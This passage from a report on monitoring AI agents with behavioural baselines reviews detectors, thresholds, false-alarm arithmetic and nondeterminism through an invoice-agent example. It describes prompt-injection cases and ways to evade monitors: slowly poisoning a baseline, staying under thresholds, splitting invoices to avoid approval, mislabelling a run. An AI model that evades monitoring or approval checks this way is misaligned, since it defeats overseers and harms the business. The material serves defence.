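Advani trained the network on 5,752 valid runs. For the main test, he had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other valid runs, and the network scored 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on another. The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. On two outside collections of attacks and failures, recall was 86% and 92%, but neither collection contained normal runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

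The network took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the language models tested as judges took more than half a second. The network would be fast enough to check a plan before the agent carries it out.

It seems a poor match for the invoice agent, though. Every run has nearly the same task, so comparing the run with the task adds little. The scores also fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, because long runs don't fit well into 128 numbers. The invoice agent averages 12 database reads, so most of its runs would be in the longer group. A general assistant that receives short and varied requests would benefit more.

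### Setting the threshold

The z-score, the isolation forest, the sequence model and Trajectory Guard each produce a score or probability, and the company has to choose the threshold for flagging a run. Zhang and colleagues set it without examples of attacks, starting from the share of normal runs they are willing to flag. If that share is 1% and the company has scores for 1,000 clean runs, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just above the 990th, which would flag ten of the clean runs.

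Ideally, the company should set the threshold using runs it didn't use to fit the model, since a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold on training runs, but then checked it on 562 others and flagged 0.89% of them, which was within their limit.

Advani instead chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a set in which half of the runs were abnormal. This is reasonable for comparing detectors but risky in an office where almost every invoice is harmless. The company also needs to account for how many detectors it runs, because five that are each allowed to flag 1% of normal runs could together flag up to 5%.

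### Renewing the baseline after a change

A new model version, new instructions or a new tool can make the old baseline wrong. The registry entry already contains the model version and a fingerprint of the instructions, so a change in either can start a renewal automatically.

New tools are a particular problem for detectors that learn tool names. Abbasi and colleagues gradually replaced known tools with unknown ones in their tests. Once fewer than about half of the calls used familiar tools, the detectors that had performed best became the worst. Their training data had included no unknown tools, so their response to one was essentially arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this, but the old alert thresholds still became unreliable.

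Most of the invoice agent's calls would still match its baseline if it gained one tool for checking warehouse receipts, but almost none would if the company replaced its accounting system. In either case, the company could replay a few hundred reconciled invoices with the new set-up, have the owner review the differences, and fit a new baseline before the agent returns to live work. The company should keep the old baseline in case it has to reverse the change.

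The company could avoid this work by letting the baseline update continuously, as Canale's does after its first 12 hours, but a patient attacker could then gradually shift what counts as normal.

### Learned and declared baselines

The owner could also write down the expected behaviour in advance as a declared baseline. For the invoice agent, this might be that each run opens one email, reads orders from one supplier, makes no more than 20 database reads and creates at most one draft. Unlike a permission, the baseline doesn't have to block anything, so a run with 25 reads could continue while someone looks into it.

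| | Learned baseline | Declared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Several hundred clean runs | The owner's knowledge of the job |
| Ready on the first day | No | Yes |
| Typical mistake | Accepts a bad habit as normal | Omits a rare but legitimate case |
| After a change | Needs new runs | Needs an edit |
| Reason for an alert | "Six standard deviations above average" | "More than the 20 reads expected" |

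Sequeira and Iqbal argue for learned baselines because hand-written policies are rigid and each agent needs its own. Their system blocked 94.3% of successful injections in two benchmarks and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. These results only partly support learned baselines, because they also trained the system on labelled attacks and used a language model to judge unclear cases. They acknowledge that it can't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number. A declared rule that payments go only to the account on file would easily stop that attack.

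Declarations can also come from the agent. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that records which tools an agent plans to use, then lists the tools the agent used without planning to and those it planned to use but didn't. This suits general assistants, for which no owner could describe every task. The plan is useful evidence only if the agent commits to it before reading anything from outside. Otherwise, a fraudster's instruction could change both the plan and the actions so that they match.

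The invoice agent's owner knows the job well enough to write the declaration first, and the company can then compare it with the clean runs. If the agent keeps exceeding 20 reads because it reopens the same order, the owner can correct that behaviour. A harmless run might also break the declaration because one invoice covers three orders, a legitimate case that the owner forgot and can add before the alerts begin.

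## Why normal behaviour is hard to define for agents

A baseline is useful only if normal runs resemble one another, but the invoice agent may take different steps each time it processes the same invoice. The company's baseline has to allow this variation, and an attacker can then do anything the baseline allows without being flagged. It therefore helps to know where the variation comes from.

### Six sources of variation

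| Source | Example | Does replaying one invoice reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The agent searches for earlier invoices before opening the order, or afterwards | Yes |
| Serving hardware | The provider's servers are busy, which tips a close choice between two steps | Yes, if the replays happen at different times |
| Different context | The email includes a long thread about a previous order | No |
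| New tasks | The first credit note arrives | No |
| Model updates | A new version starts to check every price twice | Only by comparing replays from before and after |
| Short-lived sub-agents | A sub-agent exists for 30 seconds to search purchase orders | Only if the log links it to the main run |

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

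In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their numbers. Adding three rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. *CoRun* (2026) names batching as a major cause. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, other customers' requests can change which one the model picks. *DiFR* (2025) adds that some models send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, and that the choice of parts can also depend on the rest of the batch.

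Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so can slow output. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repeatability forced its whole batch onto slower software and cut the output rate by 56%. *CoRun* tries to reduce the slowdown by padding batches to a fixed size, while *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and cache have to cooperate too. Exact repeatability would help someone investigate a strange run of the invoice agent, but it would do little to improve the baseline because the agent almost never gets the same input twice.

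Model updates are harder to notice than the registry's version field suggests. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

*D* = share of test requests that have a different outcome under the new version

Suppose the company replays 500 reconciled invoices and the outcome changes for 20 of them, either from a draft payment to referral to a person or the reverse. *D* is then 4%. The company should also replay the old version twice, because if those two runs differ on 3% of invoices, most of the 4% is ordinary variation. *RADE* also notes that *D* counts only changes in the type of outcome, so it wouldn't count a draft payment that changed from £4,900 to £9,400.

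Sub-agents may not last long enough to have a normal pattern of their own. In Pogorelec (2026), *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can also spread an attack over several agents so that each step looks acceptable. A company should log the sub-agents' calls under the main run's number and compare the whole job with the job's baseline.

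### From different words to different actions

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026), a small study, measured how much the wording of models' answers varies. Nicholson sent each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs.

| Prompt and temperature | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
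| Identical prompt, 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Reworded prompt, 0 | 57% | 27% |
| Identical prompt, 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

A score of 24% over 30 runs means about seven different answers. A perfectly consistent model would score 3%, because it would give one distinct answer across 30 runs. Both models are small and old, and neither had tools. The measure also counts an answer as new if only a comma has moved, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent would act differently.

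Actions vary much less than words. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 tasks to six models, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time. To compare two runs' tool calls, Yagubyan counted the tool names that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

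*similarity* = 1 − *changes* / *length of the longer run*

The average was 0.87, where 1 means the same tools in the same order. The arguments overlapped less, at 0.69.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 invented data problems, running each one three times. The agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the problems but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. The 84% may be too high, because the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the agent's decision.

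One of those problems was a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that passes the case to a person. The three runs would score an average of 0.6 on Yagubyan's measure, while Khatchadourian counts them as a failure to match. The opposite also happened in three compliance cases, where another model used the same tools in the same order each time but reached different decisions.

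The number of repeats also affects the strict measure. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A company that compares two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

Small differences also grow during a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the results steadier. In Yagubyan's test, 60% of the differences began in the first two tool calls. A baseline that compares runs step by step may therefore treat everything after one harmless early choice as unusual.

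Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, because it had no clear relation to whether the agent succeeded. That is reasonable for search terms and date formats but a poor guide for security, because the account number on a draft payment is also an argument.

### One baseline for two jobs

New types of task can distort a baseline even if every run is harmless. Earlier, the invoice agent's ordinary runs averaged 12 database reads with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose 10% of its runs are now month-end jobs, which check a supplier's whole account. These average 28 reads with a standard deviation of 5. If the company puts all the runs into one baseline, the average is

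0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 28 = 13.6

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, combines the variation within each job and the gap between them:

0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (28 − 12)² = 33.6

The pooled standard deviation is therefore 5.8. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the difference between the two jobs rather than variation within each. A run with 30 reads now gets three quite different scores.

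| Baseline | Average | Standard deviation | Score for 30 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 12 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Month-end jobs | 28 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 13.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

If the company flags scores above 3, it will not flag the run under the pooled baseline. That is correct for a month-end job, but an ordinary invoice with 30 reads should be reviewed. A fraudster who hijacked the agent while it was processing an ordinary invoice could make it read 19 more records than usual without triggering an alert.

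The pooled baseline also produces more false alarms. Its threshold is 31 reads, and if the month-end counts roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of month-end jobs will exceed it. Whoever handles the alerts would soon learn that nearly all of them come from month-end work, and might stop reading them.

### When a detector learns the tasks

The same confusion between tasks and attacks can make a detector look better in tests than it is. Sultan Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (May 2026) measures this effect.

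The main experiment used 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, with 605 harmless runs and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments the agent sent to a tool and the result that came back. The detectors trained on labelled examples of both kinds of run, which is an advantage over a baseline built only from normal activity.

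Some detectors received only metadata: the tool names, the length of each result and a number calculated from the arguments. Others received the content of the arguments and results as embeddings.

Zavrak scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

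| Information | Test on unseen tasks | Random split of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Content | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A random split puts some runs of a task in the training data and other runs of the same task in the test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can identify the task from the tool names and, presumably, learn how runs of that task were usually labelled. When Zavrak kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, this no longer worked, and detectors using metadata ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly. The performance of detectors using content fell much less.

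Which column applies depends on the agent. A general assistant gets new tasks all the time, so its owner should expect scores like those in the first column. The invoice agent repeats one job, so its detector can reasonably specialise in that job. But the company shouldn't count on 0.90, because part of that score may come from how the dataset distributes attacks among tasks, and real attackers won't follow the same pattern.

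The type of detector mattered less than the information it was given. With content, neural networks that modelled the links between calls reached an AUROC of 0.92 at best, and one that ignored the links reached 0.90. Two older methods based on decision trees did better, at 0.975 and 0.974, but at the standard threshold one flagged 7% of harmless runs and the other 19%. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, so two detectors with almost the same score can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

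One of the neural networks caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results and 82% of those that changed only results, but just 37% of those that changed only arguments, a small sample of 57. Replacing one file path with another barely changes an embedding, and harmless arguments vary anyway. A false account number on a draft payment is the same kind of change, which is another reason to keep the rule about the account on file.

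Zavrak also acknowledges that all the attacked runs came from one model, while the harmless runs came from eight, so the content detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. On a second collection, which had shorter runs and more than 2,000 tools, the best content score was only 0.78.

### Baselines that absorb bad behaviour

A baseline describes what usually happens, acceptable or not. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) use "baseline normalisation" for bad behaviour that persists until it becomes statistically normal. They tested OpenSearch, a common statistical detector, on login records from a small test network. It raised no false alarms but missed 38 of 51 suspicious patterns. The test didn't involve AI agents or show how many of the misses were due to normalisation.

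A baseline can include bad behaviour from the start. Suppose a fraudulent supplier is already on the company's books when the company records the supposedly clean runs used to build the baseline. Finance has reconciled the month without noticing, so the supplier's account ends up on the list of accounts the agent normally pays. The agent's own bad habits can enter the baseline in the same way. If the agent always splits large invoices into two drafts to avoid a second approval, that splitting will count as normal.

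Malicious behaviour can also enter the baseline gradually if the baseline keeps updating. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), which predates language-model agents, analyses an attacker who can't edit the training data but can send traffic that the detector learns from. It considers how much the attacker gains when they control only a limited share of that traffic.

The invoice agent's numbers show why the share matters. Suppose the company refits the baseline each month and flags runs more than three standard deviations above the average. For ordinary invoices, the threshold starts at 21 reads. A fraudster controls a share *p* of the runs and makes each one as large as possible without an alert. If the other runs stay the same, the threshold rises towards

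*limit* = 12 + 9 / √(1 − 10*p*)

| Fraudster's share of runs | Highest threshold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 21.5 reads |
| 5% | 24.7 reads |
| 9% | 40.5 reads |
| 10% | No limit |

Few outsiders could control a tenth of a company's invoices. A fault in the agent is more worrying because it can affect every run. If the average rose by two reads a month, each month's average would be only 0.7 standard deviations above the last, and after nine months 30 reads would be normal.

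*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju et al., 2026) proposes keeping flagged events out of the baseline so that it doesn't learn from an attack in progress. This is sensible but wouldn't help in either of these examples, where nothing triggers a flag. The paper doesn't claim that its system works better than existing ones. On real attacks by a security team, its detector had an AUROC of 0.73, while two simple methods reached 0.76.

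Another option is to update the baseline slowly, as *OpenEvoShield* (2026) does with its boundary of normal behaviour. That gives people longer to notice a bad trend, but legitimate changes also take longer to become part of the baseline. A better safeguard for the invoice agent would be to keep the first approved baseline and compare each new one with it. A rise from 12 reads to 30 would then be obvious, however slowly it happened. The owner would have to explain each lasting difference, which is a fair amount of work if the business changes often.

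Methods designed to detect gradual change may not save that work. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which used simulated robots, one classical method had a false-positive rate above 95% when nothing had changed. The monitors also missed disturbances that swung evenly in both directions. Language-model agents may behave differently, but a company should test such a method on its own records before relying on it. In Canale's simulated company, which went through launches, reorganisations and holidays, the detection methods kept roughly the same ranking, so a method that did well before the change was still a good choice afterwards.

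### Are agents more predictable than people?

Huang and colleagues argue that agents are more predictable in some respects, because they work towards set objectives under set constraints. They think an agent's patterns can be defined more precisely than a person's. People can be more erratic than the invoice agent, which doesn't take holidays or change jobs. A healthcare security leader quoted by Pogorelec describes authorised users who sign in several times in three months and then disappear for up to a year.

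An agent chooses its own steps. It may gather information from systems that the person who gave it the task never uses, so neither that person's history nor their job title shows what to expect. An agent's behaviour can also vary when it repeats the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. They tended to choose similar types of action across runs but in a different order, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

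An agent may also be better than a person at looking normal. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered anomaly detection the best available way to find new threats, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with legitimate activity. Huang and colleagues also expect evasion to become more sophisticated, and see the main difficulty as distinguishing an agent that has legitimately adapted from one that has been compromised.

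The two views are mostly about different kinds of agents. Normal behaviour is probably easier to define for an agent with three tools and one job than for a finance clerk, but probably harder to define for a general assistant that can use a whole company's systems than for any employee.

Security teams are also divided. In a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor, nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents. About two in five said they were very or extremely effective, and few fell in between. Only about half had any baselines for agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins, so many of those who answered "not at all effective" may not have started building them.

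In the same survey, 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This may be compatible with the first result, because non-human identities include predictable service accounts, such as those that run the same backup every night. The respondents rated themselves, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey is reasonable evidence that companies disagree about how well they are doing, but not that two in five could catch a hijacked agent.

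### Making normal easier to define

Comparing runs only with others of the same type solves the month-end problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how to find the normal range for each class of task by repeating the task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, then recording how much the runs differ. The harness should decide each run's type, for example by checking whether the company's scheduler started it as a month-end job. If the agent chose the label, a hijacked agent could call an ordinary invoice a month-end job and cut the run's score from 6 to 0.4. Rare types, such as credit notes, remain a problem.

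Checking an agent's effects instead of its wording also helps. The invoice agent may explain its work in many ways, but it should create one draft, for the right amount, to the right account. Such a check ignores most harmless variation. However, it has to cover every effect, not just the final answer, or it would miss the difference between the three "quarantine" runs. If an agent can send data out, the check can detect a disclosure only after it has happened.

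Checking the agent's actions against its purpose can catch a problem earlier. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) compares a run with a set of reference runs that all do the task properly. Drift begins at the first step after which the run no longer fits any of them. For an ordinary invoice, the references might be:

1. Email, matching order, draft payment.
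2. Email, matching order, another order from the same supplier, draft payment.
3. Email, matching order, referral to a person.

A run that opens the email, the matching order and then a different supplier's order departs from all three listed routes at the third step. According to the paper, a drifting agent may return to proper steps for a while, so one normal-looking call isn't a reason to cancel the alert. Harmless changes of route cause no alert if someone has listed them, but nobody could list every acceptable route for a general assistant. A forged invoice that leads the agent through the first route would also cause no alert.

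Narrowing the agent's job is probably the most effective of these measures, because it removes variation that the others have to work around. In Yagubyan's test, the overlap between arguments was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Task clarity mattered more than the choice of model. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved more on structured customer-service tasks than on open-ended research, and suggest that the structure may make consistent behaviour easier.

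The company could move month-end work to a separate agent with its own identity, permissions and baseline. The invoice agent would then go back to averaging 12 reads, and 30 would stand out again. However, the company would have another agent to register and maintain, and there would be more invoices that neither agent is allowed to handle. This seems worthwhile for payments, but it would make much less sense for an assistant that people bought because it could do almost anything.

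## How many attacks baselines catch, and at what cost in false alarms

Even a carefully built baseline flags some harmless runs. Attacks are so rare that a small false-positive rate can still bury the real alerts.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a large company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and an attacker hijacks one of them. The company's detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On an average day,

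*false alarms* = 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200

*real alerts* = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Staff therefore get about 200 false alarms for each real attack. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this ratio, but lowering the false-positive rate would reduce it substantially. The table is based on 95% recall throughout and an assumed review time of ten minutes per alert.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
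|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 0.5% | 33 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 20 minutes |

Limiting false alarms to ten a day requires a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A stricter threshold usually lowers recall too, so the results in the table's bottom rows are harder to achieve than they appear. Stefan Axelsson analysed this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and Canale cites his work as a reason to judge detectors by what they find within a fixed number of false alarms.

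The invoice agent handles only 1,000 invoices a month, so a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms a month, which one person could review in an afternoon. But if a fraudster hijacks one run a year, the reviewer will see about 240 false alarms that year and may have stopped looking closely by the time the real alarm arrives.

### Three detectors trained on labelled runs

Published detectors for AI agents still have false-alarm rates well above 0.1%. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to find mistakes in agents' runs. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a much smaller network to find runs hijacked by prompt injection. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) trained a language model to find attacks in workflow logs.

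| | TrajAD | DriftNet | Del Rosario's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Agents' own mistakes | Successful prompt injections | Attacks in workflow logs |
| Labelled training data | About 57,000 runs | 9,081 runs | 80,851 examples |
| Test data | About 6,300 synthetic runs | 1,722 synthetic runs | 30 synthetic logs |
| Recall | 82% | 98.5% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | About 17% | 1.5% | 66.7% |
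| False alarms in 10,000 harmless runs | 1,700 | 150 | 6,700 |

DriftNet and Del Rosario's model must be trained on labelled attacks, and TrajAD on labelled mistakes, so none of the three is a baseline in the strict sense. TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard learn from normal runs, which matters because a company that has just deployed an agent may have no attacks to label.

TrajAD (February 2026) took correct runs from a public collection, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. The altered runs fail the task, waste steps, or carry on when the agent should have stopped. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the assigned type of mistake 96.2% of the time.

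Liu and colleagues report a precision of 82.9% rather than a false-positive rate, but half of the test runs were normal and half faulty, so that precision implies a false-positive rate of about 17%. The same model without the special training had a precision of 79.1% and a recall of only 69.0%. Training made a bigger difference to finding the faulty step, which the trained model identified and recognisably described in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%.

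The training and test runs came from the same 13 tasks, which can inflate scores, so a separate test is more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained the model without any tasks from simulated physical environments, then tested it on those. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when it was trained on such tasks and 70.9% for the untrained model. It was worse at locating the mistake, scoring 38.3% compared with 52.5% when it was trained on such tasks.

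TrajAD might detect an invoice agent that opens the same purchase order five times. It is less useful against a fraudster, because a hijacked agent can draft a false payment without taking any unnecessary steps.

DriftNet, from September 2026, looks for the change in an agent's actions after it reads an injected instruction. In one example, a banking agent looks up loan fees, and the result contains a supposed policy that it must send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then adds that address as a beneficiary. DriftNet turns the text of each step into an embedding and adds four facts about the action, such as whether it involves an email address outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network processes all the steps together, classifies the whole run, and labels each step as harmless, the point where the injection entered, hijacked, or an injection the agent resisted.

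DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms in the other 947 runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared it with a simple detector that used keywords and counts of outside recipients. That detector caught 58% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the other runs. The gap was widest when the agent obeyed the attacker for only one or two steps and then returned to its task. DriftNet caught 99% of those attacks and the simple detector caught 11%. When the agent waited several steps before obeying, DriftNet caught 93% and the simple detector 17%.

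DriftNet also flagged none of the 218 runs in which an agent read an injected instruction and ignored it, so staff can deal with hijacked runs first and look at the source of the failed attacks later.

Del Rosario's model did far worse. It classified nine of 15 malicious logs as malicious, but also ten of 15 harmless ones. It classified all the others as "suspicious", so it got none of the harmless logs right. With only 15 harmless logs, the true false-positive rate could be from about 38% to 88%, but even the low end would be too high for automatic blocking.

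### What set off the false alarms

Pinjari and Saint-Germain examined all 14 of DriftNet's false alarms. Eight were ordinary runs, and six were harmless runs that the test's designers had made to look suspicious. Twelve involved browsing the web or writing code. An agent that opens an outside website and collects its links produces the same "external address" signal as one sending data to an attacker. Installing a security patch, deleting temporary files and reading logs can look like what an intruder does after breaking in.

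A higher threshold wouldn't have removed many of the 14 false alarms, because the network gave 12 of them a probability of attack above 99%. A company therefore can't assume that raising the threshold would cut DriftNet's false alarm rate from 1.5% to 0.1%.

Most of the misses were also made with high confidence. In 11 of the 12, the hijacked agent took an internal action, such as freezing a card or moving an email, with no outside address to reveal the attack. A false draft payment to an account already on file would look similar. In nine of the 12, the text meant to contain the injection had no readable instruction, so some of these misses are probably faults in the test data.

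The banking runs are closest to the invoice agent's work, and DriftNet raised only one false alarm in about 200 harmless banking runs. At that rate, the invoice agent would trigger five false alarms a month, but a single false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. DriftNet's recall was also slightly lower for banking attacks, at 95.5%.

Del Rosario's model made a more basic mistake. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model flagged it as "data exfiltration". When another agent checked disk usage and recorded the result, the model flagged an attempted resource-exhaustion attack. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the training data concerned attacks and concludes that the model learned to treat almost any series of steps as a threat. It would presumably also flag the invoice agent's normal sequence of email, purchase order and draft payment.

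Telling the model that most company workflows are harmless, and showing it one harmless and one harmful example, did not change the results. Training had raised its score on a set of multiple-choice security questions from 43% to 74%, but had not taught it what ordinary work looks like.

The 66.7% figure is therefore weak evidence against behavioural baselines, which are built from ordinary work. It came from a fine-tuned language model whose main fault was its training data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites the figure in its review of earlier detectors but wrongly lists the method as based on decision trees.

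### Why a good test score may not carry over

DriftNet's precision in the test was 98.2%, meaning almost every alert was real, but 45% of the test runs contained a successful attack. If one run in 10,000 did, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.7%.

Another problem is that DriftNet's dataset is synthetic. One language model wrote every run, so the detector may have learned that model's habits. The fictional organisation in which a run is set is also an accidental clue, because runs from the same organisation tend to belong to the same category. Someone who knew only the organisation could guess whether a run contained an attack with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always giving the most common answer.

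Pinjari and Saint-Germain report this problem and argue that it can't explain how well DriftNet locates the hijacked steps, because the organisation stays the same throughout a run. That seems right, but the overall detection score may still be too high. They also haven't tested DriftNet on real agents' records, against attackers who know how it works or on runs longer than 11 steps. The invoice agent's ordinary runs are longer than that, with an average of 12 database reads.

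### What baselines find within ten false alarms a day

Canale's simulated company gives a better idea of how baselines perform when staff can review only a few alerts, although it contains no language-model agents. The default version has 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 log entries a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and harmless events that resemble them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

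He ranked each method's alerts from most to least suspicious and counted the attacks the method found before exceeding ten false alarms a day. The results are averages over ten simulated 36-hour periods, with the first 12 hours of each used for learning.

| Method | Attacks found with all alerts | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack patterns | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
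| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned signals, combined across linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The baselines flagged more than half of the attacks, but staff would have had to read through hundreds of false alarms to find them. Legitimate business changes raised false alarms from 317 to 393 a day. When Canale multiplied the people and activity by ten, false alarms rose to about 2,700 a day.

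In his synthesis of the behavioural results, Canale still argues that baselines are necessary because only they can reveal an attacker who uses valid credentials and legitimate tools. He would combine their findings with other evidence instead of sending each one to staff as an alert.

### Combining weak signals

Canale's better methods keep a running risk score for each person, device or service. A new signal raises the score by the formula

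*new risk* = 1 − (1 − *old risk*) × (1 − *w*)

where *w* is the signal's weight. Rules that fire often get less weight:

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

Here *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times.

An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens. Suppose the invoice agent reads an unusual number of records, tries a tool it has never used and drafts a payment at an odd point in its sequence, all within a few minutes. If each signal has a weight of 0.4, the risk rises from 0.4 to 0.64 and then to 0.78. The third signal triggers an alert, though none would have done so alone.

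The linked version also passes 40% of a signal's weight to connected identities, so an odd login on a laptop raises its owner's risk. Anything with more than 150 connections doesn't pass risk on, because a popular shared service would otherwise raise the risk of nearly everyone.

These links helped most with attacks that left traces in more than one layer of the company's systems. For example, an insider might give themselves emergency access, log in to a live system and then run commands inside a service. With the same signals and ten false alarms a day, linking raised recall on such attacks from 0.62 to 0.81, but only from 0.63 to 0.66 on attacks confined to one layer.

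Linking might also help with the earlier bank-details fraud, if the change of account and a large draft both raised the supplier's risk. Canale didn't test this, and a busy supplier might produce both signals without any fraud.

The linked method raised alerts on about four identities for each attack it found, compared with about two for the version without links, so staff need a way to group related alerts. A rarity-weighted version without links produced 64% more false alarms when it lacked the inventory that shows who owns each device.

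The scores are also somewhat generous because Canale used the correct answers to set each method's threshold. He then chose thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them unchanged to seven others. The linked method still found 71% of attacks, averaged 10.9 false alarms a day, and exceeded ten a day in three of the seven periods.

The simulation contained about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. With one attack a day, the linked method would detect an average of only 0.7 attacks a day and still raise its usual 19 false alarms.

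### New attacks and real logs

People often favour baselines because they might catch attacks nobody has seen before. Canale wrote 16 of his attack types before he fixed the rules and ten afterwards. The linked method, which combines baselines with those rules, caught 97% of the earlier attacks and 30% of the later ones. The rules alone caught 85% and 22%, respectively.

Some of this drop may come from the attacks themselves, since the later types include the single-log data thefts that the original baselines didn't cover. But a company can't know which measurement it will need to catch a future attack, so scores on familiar attacks may overstate how well baselines will catch new ones.

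The results on real logs were poor. Canale used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a team hired to test its defences. Baselines found 37% of the 169 attack cases that came after the learning period, with 32,000 false alarms a day. Combining the signals cut the alerts to three a day but found no attacks. Only one version found anything within the limit of ten alerts a day, through a single alert whose evidence covered 19 of the cases.

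Legitimate users at the laboratory often log in to a machine for the first time, as the attackers did. Canale's methods had only one kind of log, so they had no other evidence to tell the two groups apart. The US defence research agency DARPA had also set up a real computer for attack exercises. On detailed records from that computer, the linked method found all three labelled attacks within minutes, but with 109 false alarms a day. No method found any of the attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day.

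These failures suggest that the company should collect more than the invoice agent's login records, though they don't show what would happen with AI agents, whose records can be far more detailed than a list of logins. The harness, the mail server and the accounting system each record a different part of a run, and a shared run number would let a detector connect those records.

### Letting a language model sort the alerts

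A language model can screen an alert, along with the events behind it, to determine whether staff need to see it. In Canale's test, the model received up to 25 events and some context, such as a person's role and usual hours. It labelled each alert malicious, harmless or in need of review, and the system closed those labelled harmless with at least 70% confidence.

One simulated period contained 73 attacks, of which the earlier stages had detected 39.

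| | No model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Detected attacks that still reached staff | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| Detected attacks that the model dismissed | None | 17 | 12 |

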